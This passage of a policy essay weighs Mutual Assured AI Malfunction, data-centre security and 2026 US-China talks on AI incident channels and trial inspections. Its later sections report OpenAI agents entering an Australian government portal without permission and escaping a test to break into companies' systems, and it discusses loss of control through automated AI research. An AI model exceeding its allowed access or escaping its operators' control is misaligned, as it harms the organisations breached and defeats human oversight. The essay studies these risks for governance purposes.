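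A state that never joined the treaty has not violated it, so members would have no legal basis for demanding consultations or inspections. They could still cut off supplies, impose sanctions, compete or use force. Cutting off supplies works best here, because a country that must import its chips can make little progress without them. Yet of the eight sets of treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only three include export controls on AI chips, and only one would stop outsiders from renting computers in member countries.

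### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (co-founder of the data company Scale AI) argued that states would use or threaten force with or without a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

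Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning:

- A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even disable a rival's nuclear forces.
- Its rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.
- The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. It could turn a small lead into a decisive one, or end in a loss of control that threatened everybody.
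- Rivals could stop it. Frontier data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the chip supply is fragile.
- A state that expected sabotage would therefore have little reason to make a bid for dominance.

The sabotage would start small, perhaps with a covert operation that spoils a training run, and escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

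The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that members of a treaty should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. He was proposing a way to enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM could begin without one. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless hope that MAIM would push states towards inspections and eventually a treaty.

A RAND game-theory paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the prediction some support. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides end up choosing sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome. The result for repeated rounds is discouraging because repetition usually helps players cooperate.

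### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence would not automatically give a state geopolitical power, because the state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost. Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects capability to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. On that view, there would be no single moment when one country could disarm another.

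Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the close race so far proves little, because a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could let the leader leap ahead. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before on some tasks somewhat supports this. At double speed, a rival six months behind trails by what used to be a year's progress, but that is still far less than the leap needed to defeat a nuclear power.

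A government's response may depend more on what its officials believe about advanced AI than on whether they are right. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the US government's usual procedures. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that Washington consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough.

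### Where is the line, and who could see it?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and radar and satellites show where it came from. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, find no equivalent in AI, where a state can move towards superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion itself as the red line. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. This is a fair point about power grids, because a blackout is obvious. Automated research is different because it is increasing gradually. If AI is already multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, as Cotra guesses, it is hard to say whether China should object at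 twenty, at fifty or only when no human researchers are left.

MIRI considers this line much too late, because agents that write ordinary software can switch from that permitted work to forbidden AI research almost at once. MIRI would draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor. That would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

Spies might not notice a rival crossing the line, wherever it was drawn. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, notes that spies can learn little about new algorithms from chips and buildings. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A rival could also mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for dominance when the buyer only wanted a national cloud service. The spying needed to tell the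 difference is hard to distinguish from spying to steal the technology.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds the second argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can't get them without a believable threat.

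### Would sabotage work, and what would follow?

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it, because a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a destroyed site, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many places. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

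Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. It can signal alarm, steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. MIRI objects that a delay seems minor to a state that expects to win everything. The attacker would then have to threaten other things the state values, such as its economy or armed forces, which is much closer to an ordinary war.

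Fear of retaliation might also deter the saboteur. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the original aggression and sabotage as self-defence. That argument might hold up legally, but the country under attack would be unlikely to accept it.

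MAIM could be unstable even if it worked. Suppose a rival's domination would do a state 100 units of harm, and the expected retaliation for sabotaging the rival's project would do 30. If sabotage succeeds half the time, it is worthwhile only when the state is more than 60% sure that the rival is about to break through. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, just over 33% is enough. Better weapons make the threat more believable, but they also make it rational to attack on weaker evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

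MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan. A state close to superintelligence should expect interference, as MAIM predicts, but agreed inspections would make that interference less likely to start with a mistake.

### Does protecting data centres help a treaty?

Protecting models against theft mostly helps a treaty hold. Stealing a finished model is the quickest form of breakout, since a fast connection can carry the weights out in hours. A deliberately slow connection, as in the draft SL5 standard, stretches the theft to months, which gives the other parties time to notice. Good security also reduces the number of states inspectors have to worry about, and it reassures a state in the lead that a rival will not use a pause to steal its best work.

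Without a treaty, the same security could make a rival more nervous. Wildeford and Delaney note that theft might let China stay competitive and so avoid being dominated. A commenter on their essay who appears to have co-written the MAIM proposal counts stealing weights as a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If strong security prevented theft, a frightened rival would have fewer options short of an attack. A leader that secured its weights would do well to offer some inspections at the same time.

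Hardening a data centre against attack is more contentious. MAIM depends on each side being able to wreck the other's projects, and concrete, air defences and spare sites weaken that ability. If a state hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of its hostile intentions.

Mazarr recommends almost the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to harden and disperse their own so that an attack would achieve little. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes the normal response. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

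The underlying disagreement is whether a sudden bid for dominance is possible. If it is, the ability to stop such a bid is valuable, and the bid might take place at a hardened site. If progress is gradual, the main effect of vulnerable sites is to encourage an attack in a crisis.

A treaty would change the choice, because inspectors could see what happened inside a hardened building. But it would fit badly with the part of Mazarr's plan that calls for hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, since inspectors would have good reason to treat a hidden site as a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten instead want every chip in a monitored facility where someone can cut the power from a single point as a last resort. That would make enforcement easier, but an attacker would also need to hit fewer sites.

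Negotiators could partly avoid this problem by judging defences by which attackers they would stop. Jamming equipment and a few interceptors can protect a site from the kind of drones that hit the Gulf in March 2026, but not from a superpower's missiles, so they would do little to help a state break out of a treaty. A sudden programme to move frontier training into mountains would be far more alarming, but underground sites take over three years to build and the other side would probably notice.

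Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement that forbids attacks on them. An AI treaty could likewise protect only declared sites, so a state that hid a data centre would leave it unprotected.

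## How could rival governments reach an agreement?

The United States and China are far from exchanging lists of data centres the way India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations. But their leaders met three times in 2026 and began to discuss the dangers of AI. Rival governments usually work up to a binding agreement through smaller steps that do less damage if they fail.

| Step | What the two sides have to do | Position in early December 2026 |
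|---|---|---|
| Talks | Name officials who meet regularly | One exchange in September, none confirmed since |
| Incident channel | Decide who warns whom, and about what | Agreed, without published rules |
| Shared definitions | Use terms that mean the same in both capitals | No shared name for the technology |
| Joint technical work | Compare tests and try out monitoring equipment | An American hope of comparing tests |
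| Trial inspections | Practise at a site that holds no secrets | No public plan |
| Binding limits | Sign and ratify a treaty | Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation" |

States can agree to a treaty without trial inspections if they can monitor compliance from outside, as they did with the 1963 test ban. They would need trial inspections to agree safely to limits on what happens inside a data centre.

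### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which both sides called "constructive", according to China Daily. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that China's account of a meeting between senior officials that August pointed to a second round, but it did not take place. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

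A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but did not mention AI.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first commitments that both the United States and China put in writing. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and create a channel for AI incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's own list of outcomes uses "AI" throughout (Xinhua, *China and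 the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

Researchers reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for systems that do not yet exist, while Trump uses it for AI in general. This difference could matter, because an official who understood "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might never report one.

Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In China's account, Xi called for both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

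| Meeting | In writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | White House: nothing about AI | Chinese spokesperson: the leaders agreed to a dialogue |
| Washington, September | Both: a dialogue, a November exchange and an incident channel | Bessent, in November: the two sides should compare ways of testing models |
| Shenzhen, November | China: Xi wants AI to stay under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions |

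The biggest claim about Shenzhen came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said the agreement meant that no major military operation should start without human involvement. These rules are different, because if a general ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second rule but break the first.

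Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the agreement. Until both governments publish the agreement Bessent described, other countries should treat it as one official's account of a conversation.

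### Has the dialogue met?

The two governments have arguably held one session of the dialogue. On 20 September, days before Xi reached Washington, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments seem to count it as the start, since they then promised a "next" exchange.

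The November exchange is harder to confirm. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session. The presidents discussed AI, so either government could say they had kept the promise, but they also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran in the same hour, which left no time for technical detail.

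The Board of Trade, which the leaders also agreed to in May, has made clearer progress. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon. Trade officials have an easier task because they can begin with a list of goods and tariffs, while AI officials first have to agree on what they are discussing.

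In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 Bessent and He lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, as CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, which is an advantage, but a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI talks too. The tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

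### What the two governments want

Trump has moved some way towards accepting limits on AI. In September he called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By early November he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind. But on the day he met Xi, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

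A treaty that capped training runs would be robust regulation by any ordinary definition. Warnings about incidents, and perhaps advance notice of the largest runs, might still count as guardrails. American negotiators therefore have room to agree to these first steps but not, at present, to a cap.

Xi's call for human control commits China to little, although it sounds stricter, because it does not specify who must be in control, of which systems, or how anyone else could check. China also wants AI to be governed mainly through the United Nations, alongside dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global rules, so direct talks are the only forum that both governments currently accept.

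Both governments tightened export controls while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

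A month earlier, on 16 October, China had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites and apps, as well as technology already public, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

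Each government has security reasons for its controls, but the American controls could make compliance with a later treaty harder to check. When a Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data centre, the centre's owner knows how many it uses and for how long. If the company moves the work to Chinese-made chips at home, foreign governments lose that record. Chinese commentators expect further curbs to push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026).

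Washington could also use the controls in negotiations, by offering to relax some chip restrictions if China accepted inspections. American officials would have to decide whether knowing more about China's AI was worth letting China have more computing power.

### A channel needs a process

Bessent wants a channel through which each side can alert the other to serious incidents. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. Public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

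The Asia Society, an American institute that studies relations with Asia, argues that when leaders promise a channel for communication, weak bureaucracies can leave it without a process for using it. A warning is useful only if the person who receives it understands the technology and can reach someone with authority to act at any hour. There is reason to worry about this in Washington, where the White House cut the staff of the National Security Council in 2025.

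A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a better model than the Cold War's red telephone. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. Officers therefore knew which events to report and did not have to judge, in the middle of an emergency, whether something was serious enough to mention.

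Two incidents from 2026 show why the definition matters for AI. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In July other OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into several companies' systems. Neither incident would qualify if the channel covered only events that caused dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A definition that included any agent entering another organisation's systems without permission would cover both, but it might also cover many trivial cases.

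A workable rule might require each government to warn the other when an AI agent has left its operator's control and could reach the other country's networks. The governments could set a deadline of a few hours for the first message and allow corrections later. They could also run the same tabletop exercise separately and compare what each would have reported, to find differences without revealing secrets.

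Even a well-designed channel may go unused. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Regular use would make either side less likely to ignore a call, because a call would not by itself signal a crisis. Duty officers could exchange a test message every day and discuss minor incidents every month. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a planned agreement between the two countries' armed forces on crisis communication, which could provide some of the staff and habits needed for this.

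### Preparing before anyone agrees

Much of the remaining work can be done without either president accepting limits. In March 2026 Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, proposed drafting treaty texts before a crisis. In May RAND proposed US-China contingency frameworks.

The 1963 test ban shows how much time an existing draft can save. The United States and Britain proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it. When Khrushchev became interested the following summer, negotiators in Moscow drew on that draft and finished in ten days.

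An AI treaty would need far more technical preparation. Suppose a crisis made both governments willing to sign one, and that willingness lasted twelve months. Starting from nothing, they might need six months to agree on definitions, nine to build and test monitoring equipment, and six to negotiate the text. That adds up to 21 months, by which time they would no longer be willing to sign. If they had already agreed on definitions, built and tested the equipment, and negotiated half the text, they would need only three months.

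A draft treaty also goes out of date because any compute threshold in it becomes too high as algorithms improve. Drafters could leave the numbers blank and settle the parts that change slowly, such as what counts as a training run, who may inspect, how an accused state can reply and how the parties revise the limits.

Verification equipment takes longer to prepare than a treaty text. IFP proposes a verification consortium and, later, a fully verifiable data centre. The consortium would help most if engineers from both countries could attack the same designs, since neither government will trust a device that only the other has examined. Sharing the design of a network tap should reveal much less than sharing a model, though each government would still want its security agencies to check what its engineers disclosed.

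Unofficial talks can help prepare for an agreement while official ones are stalled. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing recommends that scholars and retired officers discuss red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, because it considers a complete ban unrealistic. Scholars and retired officers can try out ideas that would seem like an offer if a serving official raised them. They cannot commit their governments, so their work matters only if officials read it.

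### A practice inspection

Trial inspections have helped settle a technical dispute before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its own territory. The treaty took effect in December 1990 with new verification rules.

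For AI, the host could supply 256 H100s, which would cost about $7.7 million, and train a model of no commercial or military value. A team from the host country would plant violations, such as a false entry in the job records, and the visitors would try to find them.

If the inspectors caught 12 out of 20 attempts, their measured success rate would be 60%, below the 67% needed in the earlier example, where a deal saved each side 10 units. But 20 attempts are too few to be sure that the inspectors fall short, because their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they caught 120 out of 200, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%, and negotiators would know that they needed better equipment or tougher penalties.

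The trial would also show the host what the inspectors could learn, because the host's analysts could study everything the inspectors took away and try to work out facts the inspection was supposed to hide. Both sides would then be arguing about measurements, which is easier than arguing about each other's motives.

Even after a US president signs a binding treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, or 67 if all 100 take part. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a successor can easily drop it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Chinese negotiators will want to know what would happen to an agreement after that.

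### Thirteen years at the United Nations

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show what can happen when governments negotiate with everyone at once without preparing first. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding.

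The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. The United States wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A day earlier, Bessent had called Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI a major achievement. Washington's position in Geneva suggests that it finds the principle of human involvement much easier to accept than a legal duty.

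Governments frustrated with a forum like this can leave and negotiate elsewhere. In October 1996 Canada invited countries that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel landmines to negotiate one separately, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still helped people because every country that gave up landmines made some places safer. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover the companies that most need restraining.

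The United States and China should be able to move faster on their own than in talks with more than a hundred countries, but other countries would still matter. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply essential parts of the chip industry, and developers might move elsewhere if a limit applied only to the United States and China. The two governments could draft the first text and then invite others to join, as the nuclear powers did with the test ban. China might accept this approach more readily if the UN had a role in the final agreement.

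### Would a crisis help?

Many advocates of preparation expect leaders to accept serious limits only after a disaster or a near miss. Chernobyl is the most encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first kept quiet. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt warning of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on the subject in 1985.

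Covid-19 had a very different effect from Chernobyl. The United States and China blamed each other for the pandemic, and they still disagree about how it began. The World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States did not take part. Countries also disputed who should pay for what, whereas after Chernobyl everyone knew which reactor had exploded and the remedy required little of anyone.

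An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic. The Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as "intentional escalation". If the agent that entered the Australian portal had entered a Chinese one, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had made a mistake or an American agency was spying. In 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for limits on the pace of AI, Trump suspected a plot to help China, while Chinese state-backed media suspected a plot to help the United States.

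A crisis could make a treaty more or less likely, depending on what the governments believe caused it. To use invented numbers, the chance of a treaty might be 5% in a normal year. After a crisis, it might rise to 30% if both governments believe the event was an accident, but fall to 1% if either suspects the other of causing it.

chance of a treaty = 0.30 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that both believe it was an accident

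If p is 20%, the chance of a treaty is about 7%, barely higher than in a normal year. If p is 70%, it is about 21%. If p is below roughly 14%, the crisis makes a treaty less likely than before. The calculation leaves out the harm the crisis itself would do, including the risk of war, so it is not a reason to hope for a crisis.

An incident channel, agreed definitions and investigators whom both sides trust would all raise p. They would have to exist before the two sides suspect each other, because after that an offer to share evidence looks like a trick. Washington and Beijing could begin with the July breakout, which is over and which OpenAI has already disclosed. American officials could send a report on it through the new channel, and Chinese officials could reply with the questions they would have asked on the first night.
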